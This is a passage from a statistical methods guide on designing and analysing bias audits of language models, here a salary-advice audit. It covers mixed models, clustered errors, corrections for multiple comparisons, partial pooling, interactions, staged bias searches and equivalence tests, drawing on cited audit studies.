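Crossing every offer with every name is not the most efficient arrangement either. Judd and colleagues show that, for the same number of answers, giving each participant different faces is always more powerful because the experiment includes many more faces. In the extreme case, each of the 2,000 pairs would have its own offer and its own two names, and the $380 figure would be correct. Nobody has 2,000 suitable names per group, so a practical compromise is to split the audit into blocks. Five blocks, each crossing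 40 offers with ten names per group, also take 4,000 calls but include 200 offers and 50 names per group. The minimum detectable difference falls to about $730, and both groups still receive every offer.

Repeated draws are still useful for examining individual offers and for estimating *ε*. They also make sense when each new scenario is expensive, for instance because a doctor has to write it.

### The term the formula leaves out

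The effect of a name may depend on the offer. For example, a model could give Emily a higher figure as a nurse than the averages for her name and group would predict, but an ordinary one as an electrician. If these name-by-offer effects have a standard deviation of *γ*, they add 2*γ*²/(*SN*) to the variance, and extra draws do not reduce this term.

With *γ* = $1,000, the minimum detectable difference would rise by about $130 for the audit with ten offers and by $4 for the one with 100, so leaving the term out has little effect when both samples are large. But the term itself is not always small. Judd and colleagues describe a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. The combination of rater and face accounted for 33% of the variance, more than the faces (26%) or the raters (15%) alone. An auditor who draws only one answer per prompt cannot separate this variation from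 the randomness of the answers. The estimate of *ε* then includes both, so the formula stays correct for that design.

### Estimating the components from a pilot

Auditors don't know *τ*, *σ* and *ε* before the audit, so they have to estimate them from a pilot. Generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing developed to study exam marks, divides the work into two steps. The first estimates how much each source contributes to the variance. The second puts those estimates into a formula like the one above to predict the precision of untried designs.

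For the salary audit, a pilot of 20 offers, eight names per group and three draws takes 960 calls. The auditor can then work out the components almost by hand:

1. Calculate the variance of the three answers to each prompt and average it over all prompts. This is *ε*².
2. Calculate the gap between the groups for each offer, take the variance of the 20 gaps, and subtract 2*ε*²/24, the part that comes from random answers. What is left is *τ*².
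3. Average each name's figures over the offers, take the variance of these averages within each group, and subtract *ε*²/60. What is left is *σ*².

The subtraction matters. If *σ* is really $500, the name averages in this pilot will have a standard deviation of about $690, and an auditor who used that figure would overestimate how many names the audit needs. (If particular combinations of name and offer matter, steps 2 and 3 also have to subtract their share.)

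The number of scenarios and names limits how well a pilot can do this. With 20 offers, an estimate of $3,000 for *τ* has a 95% interval from about $2,200 to $4,500, so the minimum number of offers for the $1,200 threshold could be from 26 to 111. The uncertainty can be much larger with very few units. In simulated data from Kishore's (2026) tutorial, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, three models scored pieces of writing, and the upper limit for the variance between models was more than 50 times the estimate.

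Kishore's example also shows how repeating a prompt can make scores look more reliable than they are. Five runs of one model with one prompt had a reliability of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. When differences between prompts and models also counted as error, the reliability of a single score was 0.74. Running the same prompt and model five times raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

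Messing found the same with real data from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated accuracy. Messing used a pilot of 30 questions to plan how to spend the budget, and the plan was to add new questions until they ran out and then new wordings. Spending the budget on asking every question three times instead produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error.

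A pilot is therefore a better way to choose the number of draws than a fixed rule. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, first proposed fixed numbers of draws for studies of which brands chatbots recommend, then withdrew them after finding that the figures behind them came from synthetic data. The corrected version sets the number of draws per prompt at four times the ratio of the variance between repeated answers to the variance between prompts, which gives a reliability of 0.8. One or two draws per prompt were enough across 250 different questions, but the estimate from five versions of a single question was too uncertain to support any number. Because the rule concerns how reliably an audit tells prompts apart, it is better suited to examining individual scenarios than to estimating the average gap.

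Stored responses can ruin the estimate of *ε*. When Anand sent identical requests through an online service, 99.8% of the repeats initially came back as stored copies of the first answer, which would have made the model seem almost perfectly consistent. Recording the identifier attached to each response exposed the problem, and an auditor should do the same in the pilot.

### Mixed models

The analysis of the full audit has to respect the same structure as the plan. A mixed model estimates the gap and the sources of variation together. It treats each salary figure as the sum of an overall average, the group's effect, the offer's pay level, the offer's own departure from the average gap, the name's effect and a random remainder. In the statistics program R, with the package lme4, the formula is

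`salary ~ group + (group | offer) + (1 | name)`

The part in the first brackets lets both the pay level and the gap vary between offers. Leaving out "group" there would assume that the gap is the same for every job, and the standard error would omit its largest component. The auditor should code the two groups as +0.5 and −0.5, so that the estimated effect is the gap. Judd and colleagues point out that with codes of 0 and 1, the variance between offers would describe only the group coded 0. An audit with several draws per prompt can add a term for each combination of offer and name.

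Another mistake is to tell the software that names are nested within offers, as pupils are within schools. It would then treat Emily in the first offer and Emily in the second as two unrelated names, and the standard error would leave out most of the variation between names. Judd and colleagues have seen this error in published studies and warn that it can seriously inflate false positives.

Mixed models work well when answers are missing at random. When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no variance component changed by more than 0.001. But refusals and malformed answers are rarely random. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports an audit of start-up funding decisions in which Claude Fable 5.1 broke the required answer format for 0.73% of prompts with minority names and 0.27% of those with majority names. The decisions were all still readable, so Facchini recovered the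 answers instead of dropping them.

### Clustered errors and the wild cluster bootstrap

Clustered standard errors need fewer assumptions. The auditor runs an ordinary regression, then calculates standard errors that allow for any pattern of correlation among answers from the same cluster, such as all the answers for one name. The method adds up the errors within each cluster before squaring them, so errors in the same direction accumulate while errors in opposite directions cancel.

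Clustering only on names or only on offers leaves out the variation from the other. In the audit with 100 offers and 20 names per group, a test based only on differences between names would use a standard error of about $196 instead of $358 and would produce false positives about 27% of the time. A test based only on differences between offers would produce them about 8% of the time, because the offers contribute most of the variance. Clustering on both, or fitting the mixed model, accounts for both sources of variation.

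Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters. The wild cluster bootstrap, which Facchini credits to Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), deals with this by simulation. The auditor fits the regression with the gap between groups forced to zero and keeps the residuals. For each name, the auditor then tosses a coin to decide whether to keep all of that name's residuals or reverse all their signs. Adding them back to the fitted values gives an artificial data set in which names still differ but the groups do not. The auditor calculates the test statistic for this data set and repeats the process, 1,999 times in Facchini's main comparison. The p-value is the share of simulated statistics at least as far from zero as the real one.

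Two names per group are too few for an audit, even with the bootstrap. Four names allow only 16 patterns of signs, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/16, or 0.125. A permutation test has a minimum p-value for the same reason.

### Effects within names and between names

Facchini's audit shows how much it matters whether a comparison is made within each name. Models from five providers read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest, and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The audit used 36 names, with three women's and three men's names for each of six origins, such as French, Han Chinese and Roma. Every name appeared with three elite universities and three others. Each pairing of name and university was repeated 25 times, so running one model on one pitch took 5,400 calls.

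The audit estimates the effect of an elite university by comparing prompts that use the same name. Amy Johnson from Harvard and Amy Johnson from the University of Utah share whatever the model associates with the name, so those associations cancel out. No name belongs to two origins, so estimating the effect of origin requires comparing different names. That comparison has only six names on each side, however many calls the audit makes.

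In 14 of 16 runs, elite universities attracted more money for at least 34 of the 36 names. The differences between origins depended more on individual names. Leaving out a single name changed a difference by up to 0.19 standard deviations, and reversed the sign of at least one difference in 13 of the 16 runs. All the reversed differences were originally 0.10 standard deviations or less in size.

Facchini also reports enough to work out how much the average investment varies from name to name. In the first run of GPT-4.1, the averages for names of the same origin and gender had a standard deviation of €4,643. Randomness in the answers alone would have produced €2,677. Subtracting the square of the second figure from the square of the first leaves a standard deviation of about €3,800 due to the names themselves. With six names per origin, this variation alone makes the minimum detectable difference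 between two origins about €6,100, or 5% of the average investment, and more calls with the same names cannot lower it.

Some conclusions depended on the unit of analysis. Between September 2025 and September 2026, GPT-4.1's preference for French over White American founders fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. Treating each call as independent gave a p-value below 0.001 after correction for nine comparisons, while clustering on names gave 0.131. The names may also be weak cues, since ChatGPT generated them and nobody tested how people perceive them.

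When the salary audit signals race through names, it has to compare answers across different names. If race is stated directly, the auditor can add "I'm Black" or "I'm White" to the same prompt and keep the name fixed. The term for names then drops out of the formula, and an audit using 100 offers with 2,000 answers per group could detect a gap of about $900. The result would apply only to direct statements of race.

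### When scenarios can be treated as fixed

Facchini's first two studies used a single pitch, for a language-learning tool. An audit with one scenario cannot estimate *τ*, and its result is established only for that pitch. A third study added five other businesses. The premium for elite universities was positive in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, but its size varied between pitches by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 among the five models that always showed it. A single pitch was therefore enough to indicate the direction of the premium, but not its size.

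Treating the scenarios as fixed removes *τ*²/*S* from the formula, and treating the names as fixed removes 2*σ*²/*N*. Each omission lowers the minimum detectable difference but limits the claim to the scenarios or names tested.

| Claim about | 10 offers, 2 names, 100 draws | 100 offers, 20 names, 1 draw |
|---|---|---|
| Offers and names like these | $3,020 | $1,000 |
| Offers like these, with these names only | $2,680 | $900 |
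| These offers only, with names like these | $1,440 | $550 |
| These offers and these names only | $320 | $320 |

The last row is close to the $380 that came from treating all pairs as independent. That calculation is roughly right for a claim such as "this model recommends more for Emily and Anne than for Lakisha and Tanisha in these ten job offers", but wrong for a claim that extends to other names or job offers. Wolsiefer describes the same limit for tests of implicit attitudes, where results from fixed stimuli carry over to new participants only if researchers use exactly the same stimuli again.

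Sometimes the auditor wants only the narrower claim. A company whose chatbot advises on 12 standard job grades can test all 12, so it has no other grades to generalise to. A developer who checks whether an update widened the gap on an established set of prompts is also asking only about those prompts. Messing makes the distinction by purpose, treating questions and wordings as samples but the scoring models as fixed, because researchers choose the models deliberately.

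Auditors write their own scenarios, so the scenarios are never a random sample, and the formula cannot correct for a writer who thinks only of office jobs. Treating the scenarios as fixed does not solve this problem, because readers will still apply the result to other jobs. It is better to include *τ* and describe the kind of scenario the audit covers.

The scenarios also have to differ in ways that matter. If an auditor writes ten offers for each of ten occupations, and half of the variance in the gap lies between occupations, the minimum detectable difference is about $2,040, twice what the formula gives for 100 unrelated offers. Choosing only similar scenarios lowers *τ* and raises power, but the result then applies to a narrower range of requests.

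### How long an audit stays valid

Most audits also sample only one date. Facchini repeated the start-up audit over 13 months to see whether its results lasted. Of the four models tested in September 2025, the providers had retired two by the following September, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only GPT-4.1 still answered under the same name. Its premium for elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a joint test of nine effects showed that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005).

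When Facchini clustered on names, no single effect had changed significantly after correction, and joint tests of many effects can reject the null hypothesis too often with only 36 clusters. The evidence that GPT-4.1 itself changed is therefore moderate. Five weeks later its premium was almost the same, at 0.38. Claude Fable 5.1's premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 over those five weeks, although the model name and settings had not changed. Facchini ran each model only twice in that period, so it is unclear whether the rise was lasting or ordinary variation.

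Replacement models differed more clearly. The gap in how often DeepSeek's model funded founders from elite and other universities grew from 7 percentage points in the old version to 33 in the new one. Among funded founders, the gap in the amount shrank from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who measured only the gap in amounts would have concluded that the bias had fallen.

Facchini concludes that an audit has no fixed period of validity. The premium was positive in all 16 runs, but its size changed. The providers' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice instead of the six they had promised. All of these periods are shorter than the year between New York City's required audits. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes.

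Dates can go into the formula like any other sample. If the salary gap drifted by $300 from week to week, the smallest average gap over the year that an audit of 100 offers could detect in a single week would be about $1,310, not $1,000. Spreading the same 4,000 calls over four well-separated weeks would reduce that to about $1,090.

Whether to reuse the prompts in a repeat audit depends on what the auditor wants to learn. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Judd and Kenny, 2015) argues that a replication needs new stimuli, and often more of them, to show that the first result did not depend on the original set. An auditor who wants to know whether the model has changed should send the old prompts again, because the peculiarities of each offer and name then cancel out when the two audits are compared. If the change affects all offers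 and names equally, repeating the 4,000 calls can detect a shift of about $460 in the gap, less than half the smallest gap that the original audit could detect.

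## Testing many groups, tasks and models

The sample sizes calculated so far are for a single comparison, between Black and White names, but many audits make many more comparisons. Suppose an auditor tests eight identities (men and women from each of four racial groups) on three tasks (salary advice, hiring and lending) with five models. Eight identities form 28 pairs, so there are 28 × 3 × 5 = 420 possible comparisons. If the auditor only compares White men with each of the other seven identities, there are 7 × 3 × 5 = 105.

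Even if every model treated everyone alike, an average of 21 of the 420 tests (5%) would be significant. Within one task and one model, there is about a 51% chance that at least one of the 28 pairs differs significantly. Across all 15 combinations of task and model, at least one false finding is practically certain. An auditor who reported only the significant results could report many disparities that don't exist.

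### Three corrections applied to the same results

Suppose the seven comparisons with White men, for one task and one model, give the p-values below. Five are under 0.05. The other columns show the threshold each correction sets for each p-value.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0143 |
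| 3 | 0.023 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.0214 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0286 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 | 0.0357 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.0071 | 0.0250 | 0.0429 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.0071 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the significance threshold for every p-value. If each of seven tests has a false-positive risk of 0.05/7, the risk of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum, which is 5%. This limit holds however the tests are related, although *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) describes the correction as assuming independent tests. When the tests are positively correlated, the correction is stricter than it needs to be.

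Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/7. If that p-value passes, the method compares the next smallest with 0.05/6, the one after that with 0.05/5, and so on until one fails. All the larger p-values then fail too. In the table, 0.008 passes and 0.023 doesn't, so two results are significant. Like Bonferroni, Holm limits the risk of any false finding in the whole set to at most 5%, and it never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni does. Bonferroni is still convenient for planning a sample because it has only one threshold.

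The Benjamini–Hochberg method starts with the largest p-value and works down. The threshold for the *i*-th smallest p-value is 0.05 × *i*/7. The auditor stops at the first p-value that meets its threshold, then counts it and every smaller one as significant. Here 0.041 misses its threshold and 0.027 meets its own, so four results are significant, including 0.023, which is above its own threshold. This method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the significant results, but it doesn't limit the risk of having at least one false finding. Its guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of dependence between tests, but not all.

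The choice between the Benjamini–Hochberg and Holm corrections matters most when an audit finds many effects. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026), 281 of 368 demographic coefficients were significant without a correction, 276 with Benjamini–Hochberg and 222 with Holm. Because so many p-values were small, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the 276th smallest was 0.0375, while Holm's threshold after 222 rejections was about 0.0003.

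The Holm correction suits an audit in which any single finding could lead a company to withdraw a product, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a screening audit, whose findings will be tested again.

### What a correction costs

A stricter threshold needs a larger sample. If *z* is the number of standard errors an estimate must exceed after the correction, the sample for 80% power grows by a factor of

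$$\left(\frac{z + 0.84}{2.80}\right)^2$$

The table gives this factor for the Bonferroni correction. The last column shows the power of an audit that applies the correction but keeps the sample size planned for one test.

| Tests | Threshold | Sample needed | Power with the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 80% |
| 7 | 0.0071 | 1.6 times | 54% |
| 36 | 0.0014 | 2.1 times | 35% |
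| 105 | 0.00048 | 2.4 times | 24% |
| 420 | 0.00012 | 2.8 times | 15% |
| 1,386 | 0.000036 | 3.1 times | 9% |

The sample needed for each test grows slowly as tests are added. Going from 36 tests to 1,386, an almost 40-fold increase, multiplies the sample needed for each by only about 1.5. The added sample must consist of independent units, so repeating the same prompts will not make up for the power lost to a multiple-testing correction. The salary audit with 100 offers and 20 names per group can detect a gap of $1,000 in a single test, about $1,260 as one of seven tests and about $1,550 as one of 105.

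Having too few names per group can also make it impossible for any result to pass a Bonferroni correction. A permutation test with five names per group cannot give a p-value below 0.0079, which is just above the threshold for seven tests. Seven tests therefore require at least six names per group, 105 tests require eight, and 1,386 require ten. The number of permutations matters too if they are sampled at random. With 1,999 random permutations, the p-value cannot go below 0.0005, which is too high to pass the correction for 105 tests.

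### Which tests belong to one family

All three methods depend on how many tests are in the family of comparisons, and no formula determines that number. A sensible rule is to group the tests that support the same claim. If the auditor will write "this model disadvantages at least one group", the family includes the tests for every group and task on that model. If five companies will each read only the result for their own model, each model can have its own family. But if a headline will say "two of five models are biased", the tests on all five models belong in one family.

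The family of tests has to include every comparison the auditor made, even those left out of the report. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on the MMLU benchmark. The ranking has only eight gaps between neighbours, but he corrected for all 36 pairs of models. Three of the eight gaps were not significant. Correcting for every pair sacrificed little statistical power because he used Holm's method. The other 33 pairs were clearly significant, so the smallest p-value among the last three was compared with a threshold of 0.05/3 rather than 0.05/36.

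A correction for multiple comparisons should also count those that a researcher could easily have made. Gelman and colleagues discuss a survey analysis in which very attractive parents had more daughters than everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. Attractiveness had five levels and the survey had several waves, so they count about 20 reasonable ways to make the comparison. Correcting for 20 comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025, which the result does not meet.

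Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction only to results that are already significant at the same level removes none of them. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared eight combinations of race and gender in 98 sentences from medical records. It applied the correction to "all reported findings", and all 17 significant findings remained significant. If the correction covered only those 17, this was guaranteed. The procedure keeps every result when the largest p-value is below its threshold, which here is 0.05 × 17/17 = 0.05, and all 17 p-values were already below 0.05.

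Correcting within smaller families of tests is more defensible but still raises the overall risk of a false finding. Sorokovikova and colleagues corrected their 720 exam comparisons separately for sex, ethnicity and migrant type, because they did not want to compare across those categories. Each family then has its own 5% risk, so the chance of at least one false finding across the three could approach 15%. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrected its tests of individual words within each comparison, but not across its nine domains or its several models and metrics. It therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive, which is a reasonable way to report uncorrected results.

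An auditor can avoid most of the power lost by correcting for many tests by naming one primary test before collecting any data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did alongside their 36 planned contrasts. The primary test keeps the ordinary 5% threshold, and the correction applies only to the rest. But the auditor has to guess where the problem lies. If the primary test compares Black and White names in hiring, only the less powerful secondary tests can detect a penalty for Asian names in lending. To keep the total risk of a false positive at 5%, the auditor can divide it, for instance by giving the primary test 4% and the others 1% between them. The primary test then needs about 7% more data than it would at 5%.

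### When results share a reference group

All seven comparisons with White men use the same set of answers for White men. If the names chosen for White men happen to draw high figures, all seven gaps widen together. A reader may then count seven similar gaps as seven separate pieces of evidence, even though they all come from one unlucky set of names.

With equal samples, any two of these comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. The average number of false findings is still 0.35, but they tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one is about 23%, compared with 30% for independent tests. The Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this correlation, and Arawjo warns that it is too conservative for comparisons that share items. Dunnett's test, which is designed for comparisons with a shared control group, needs only a slightly smaller sample here, about 1.5 times the single-test sample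 instead of 1.6. It requires an estimate 2.61 standard errors from zero, while Bonferroni requires 2.69.

Another solution is to compare each group with the average of all eight, which is much less noisy than the average for one group. If the model treats one group differently and the other seven alike, this comparison needs about 57% of the sample required for a comparison with White men. However, the average depends on which groups the auditor included, and many readers will want to know the gap between Black women and White men in dollars.

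### Partial pooling

Gelman and colleagues would replace these corrections with a hierarchical model. They argue that true differences are almost never exactly zero, so auditors should worry less about false positives than about getting the direction or size of a difference wrong. Their model treats the groups' true effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the overall average. The fraction of a group's deviation that remains is

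$$\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{variance between groups} + SE^2}$$

where *SE* is the standard error of one group's average. Suppose the true averages for eight identities have a standard deviation of $310 and each estimate has a standard error of $253. The fraction is 0.6, so the model would estimate a group observed $800 below the average to be $480 below it. A gap of 2.5 standard errors between two groups shrinks to about 1.94 and is no longer significant.

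A simulation compared the hierarchical model with ordinary significance tests, using experiments in eight schools with small true differences. Ordinary tests of the 28 pairs of schools found at least one significant difference in 47% of 1,000 runs, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. The direction of the difference was correct in 63% of the ordinary tests' significant results and 89% of the model's. However, the model found fewer significant differences, in 0.5% of comparisons, compared with 7% for the ordinary tests.

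Pooling depends on whether the groups plausibly come from one distribution, and discrimination often doesn't fit that assumption. If a model recommends $1,200 less to Black women and treats the other seven identities alike, pooling with the same standard error would shrink the gap to about $890. Pooling also shrinks estimates most for the groups with the least data, which in an audit may be the groups most at risk. Auditors can prevent this uneven shrinkage by collecting equal samples, but eight groups are too few to check the shape of the distribution.

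A hierarchical model does not by itself remove the need for a correction for multiple comparisons. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret general claims, applied no correction on the grounds that its model pooled participants and items. Such a model shrinks the estimates for individual participants and items, but it does not shrink the differences between conditions unless the researcher also gives those differences a common distribution. The mixed model for the salary audit likewise does not shrink the differences between demographic groups, because it pools only offers and names.

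### The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups

Many audits summarise their results by the largest gap between any two groups. That number is positive even for a perfectly fair model, because some group always comes out highest by chance. If the groups are identical and each group's average has a standard error of *s*, the largest gap averages about 1.13*s* for two groups, 2.06*s* for four and 2.85*s* for eight.

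The standard error of a gap between two chosen groups is √2 × *s*, so 2.85*s* is about 2.01 standard errors of the gap. If all eight groups had the same true average, an auditor who picked the groups with the highest and lowest averages and ran an ordinary test on them would therefore find a significant difference about half the time. In the salary audit with 100 offers and 20 names per group, *s* is $253, and the largest gap among eight such groups would be about $720. With ten offers and two names per group, it would be about $2,170, well above the $1,200 threshold. Tukey's range test corrects for this selection, so with eight groups the largest gap is significant only above 4.29*s*, or about $1,085 in the larger audit.

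Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that every common summary of disparity they examined is biased upward, including the maximum gap, the ratio of highest to lowest and the average deviation. In one of their simulations, a model's true accuracy is 80% for each of 100 groups of 50 people, but the best and worst groups would typically appear to differ by about 28 percentage points. Comparing these summaries across characteristics is also misleading, because dividing the same people into more groups increases the apparent disparity.

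They recommend estimating the variance between groups and subtracting the part due to sampling:

$$\text{true variance} \approx \text{variance of the group averages} - \text{average of } SE^2$$

If the eight averages have a standard deviation of $400, subtracting the noise variance ($253 squared) from their variance leaves a standard deviation of about $310. A standard bootstrap interval around this estimate is very unreliable because resampling adds a second layer of noise to the sampling noise already in the data. When all groups were equal in the simulation, none of the 1,000 intervals included the true variance of zero. Subtracting both layers of noise raised the share that did to over 99%. On census data, the uncorrected method found clear differences by race and age in how often a model correctly identified high earners. After the correction, the intervals included zero.

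Absolute values cause the same problem, as they did in Lukk's dollar figures. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 models refuse requests to gain or remove power more often for some nationalities. Different models might favour different sides, so the researchers averaged the absolute size of each model's bias and subtracted the value expected by chance. With 25 changed answers, chance gives an average imbalance of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the subtraction, the bias was 0.14 between countries on the American and Chinese sides and −0.004 between two neutral countries.

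An auditor who still wants to report the worst-treated group can identify it using half of the scenarios and half of the names, then measure its gap using the remaining scenarios and names. Selecting the group this way doesn't inflate the second estimate.

### Testing whether race and gender interact

A claim that a model penalises Black women in particular usually implies an interaction, meaning that the racial gap differs between women and men. The auditor estimates it by subtracting one gap from the other:

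$$(\text{White women} - \text{Black women}) - (\text{White men} - \text{Black men})$$

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) compares the samples needed to estimate an average gap and an interaction. If *N* answers with a standard deviation of *σ* are divided equally among the four groups, the standard error is 2*σ*/√*N* for the average racial gap and 4*σ*/√*N* for the interaction. Because the standard error is twice as large, an interaction the same size as the average gap requires four times the sample. The title's figure of 16 assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average gap, which quadruples the required sample again.

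In the salary audit, 196 independent pairs, half of them pairs of women, are enough to detect an average racial gap of $1,200. The number of pairs needed to test for an interaction between race and gender depends on how much the racial gap differs between women and men.

| Gap among women | Gap among men | Interaction | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $900 | $600 | 3,140 |
| $1,800 | $600 | $1,200 | 785 |
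| $2,400 | $0 | $2,400 | 196 |

The last row is the most favourable case, in which the penalty falls entirely on women. Gelman (2023), in a later post on the same rule, notes that detecting the interaction then takes no more data than detecting the average gap, though the average is no longer very interesting. In the first row, an audit of 196 pairs has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. When it does, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true size, because only a large overestimate can reach significance.

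Auditors often report that a gap was significant for women but not for men without testing whether the two gaps differ. With 98 pairs of each gender and the gaps in the first row, the women's gap would typically lie 2.5 standard errors from zero and the men's 1.5, but the difference between them would lie only 0.7 standard errors from zero. Martorell and colleagues avoid this mistake by testing the difference directly whenever an effect appears in one type of request but not in another.

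An auditor can test some claims about Black women without testing for an interaction between race and gender. If a model lowers its figure by $1,000 for Black names and by another $1,000 for women's names, Black women get the lowest figures even though there is no interaction. To show that they receive less than White men, the auditor only has to compare those two groups.

### A staged search for unknown biases

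Some auditors don't know in advance what to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for influences that models don't mention in their reasoning. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. For each task, a language model read 30 applications and proposed features that might sway a decision, from the applicant's gender to the formality of the writing. After removing duplicates and features that were hard to change in isolation, the researchers had 79 to 152 features per task. Another model then rewrote each application in two versions, with and without a given feature.

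The search ran in four to six stages, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number each time. It dropped a candidate if the model cited it as a reason in more than 30% of the relevant answers. For the others, McNemar's test compared the two versions, with a Bonferroni correction for all the candidates that entered testing in that run. Two rules could end a test early:

- A candidate counted as significant if it passed an O'Brien–Fleming threshold, a method from clinical trials that is very strict at first. If the final threshold is 0.001, the one at the halfway point is about 0.000003, so the early look adds almost nothing to the risk of a false finding.
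- After at least 25 discordant pairs, the search dropped a candidate whose simulated chance of ever reaching significance was below 1%. Dropped candidates still counted in the Bonferroni correction.

Early stopping saved about a third of the cost, which totalled $5,043. The search found 52 biases, averaging 3.4 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial or ethnic effect favoured minorities, though many of these are the same bias tested in slightly different ways. The correction applied within each of the 21 combinations of model and task, so at most about one false finding would be expected. Most of the 52 are therefore probably real effects of the rewritten text, though a rewrite may have changed more than the intended feature.

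Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that the minimum detectable difference is about 4 to 5 points with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, assuming that 20% of pairs are discordant. At 5%, the lowest share they observed, 1,600 pairs could detect a difference of about 2.3 points. Their strict thresholds suppress borderline results, so the number of biases they report is a lower bound. They describe their effect sizes as lower bounds for the same reason, but the sizes are more likely to be too high, because an effect near the detection limit passes only when its estimate happens to be large. Limited power would also explain why five runs of the search on one model found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice.

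The paper also reports that 17 of the 52 confidence intervals include zero, which seems to contradict the tests. The intervals come from a formula for two unrelated samples, which ignores the pairing and makes them wider. For one model's preference for Spanish speakers, the published interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points, but the paired test's p-value of 0.0000006 implies an interval of about 2.4 to 5.6.

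A wide search can also hide effects that a narrow one would find. When the researchers tested 281 candidate biases on Gemma 2 9B, the significance threshold fell to 0.00018 and no demographic effect was significant. They call this a stronger negative result than finding biases that the model openly discusses. Yet an advantage of 1.8 points for African-American applicants had a p-value of 0.002, which would have been significant after Bonferroni correction for up to 25 tests.

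## Showing that a difference is absent or small

A lack of significant results does not show that a model treats groups alike, because a small audit can miss a large gap. Suppose the salary audit uses ten offers and two names per group, which gives a standard error of $1,079, and finds a gap of $1,500. This gap is not significant, but the data fit a true gap of $3,000 as well as they fit no gap, because $1,500 is equally far from both.

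Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no difference. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the result as showing no effect, while only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real one. In an early audit of pain ratings, *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) found no significant difference by race in ratings from GPT-4, Gemini Pro and medical trainees. They concluded from this that models rate pain "similarly" between races, except where false beliefs about race were present, but they set no limit on how different two ratings could be and still count as similar.

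### Two one-sided tests

No sample can show that a gap is exactly zero. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that an equivalence test instead checks whether any gap that exists is too small to matter. The auditor first sets a margin, such as $1,200 in either direction, and then tries to reject two hypotheses: that the true gap is at least $1,200 in favour of White names, and that it is at least $1,200 in favour of Black names. The auditor can claim equivalence only if one-sided tests at the 5% level reject both. The two tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the true gap cannot lie beyond both margins at once.

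A 90% confidence interval gives the same result. It extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which leaves 5% at each end, matching the 5% level of each test. If the whole interval lies inside the margin, both tests succeed.

An equivalence test supplements the ordinary test of whether the gap is zero. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) describes the four results that the two tests can give together. The table shows an example of each for the salary audit with a $1,200 margin.

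| Estimated gap (standard error) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 ($410) | −$375 to $975 | −$504 to $1,104 | Below the margin, and no gap detected |
| $500 ($200) | $171 to $829 | $108 to $892 | A gap exists but is below the margin |
| $1,500 ($410) | $825 to $2,175 | $696 to $2,304 | A gap exists and may exceed the margin |
| $600 ($410) | −$75 to $1,275 | −$204 to $1,404 | Inconclusive |

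An ordinary significance test would report the first and last rows in the same way, as "no significant difference".

### How many pairs equivalence takes

If the true difference is zero, the estimate can stray too far in either direction. For 80% power, the auditor can accept a 10% risk on each side, and 10% of a bell curve lies more than 1.28 standard errors above its centre. The margin therefore has to be 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors wide. Squaring that gives

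$$n = 8.56 \times \left(\frac{SD}{\text{margin}}\right)^2$$

With a standard deviation of $6,000 and a margin of $1,200, the salary audit needs about 214 independent pairs (8.56 × 25), compared with 196 to detect a $1,200 gap. For yes-or-no answers, the share of discordant pairs replaces the squared standard deviation. If 10% of pairs are discordant, a 2-point margin requires about 2,140 pairs.

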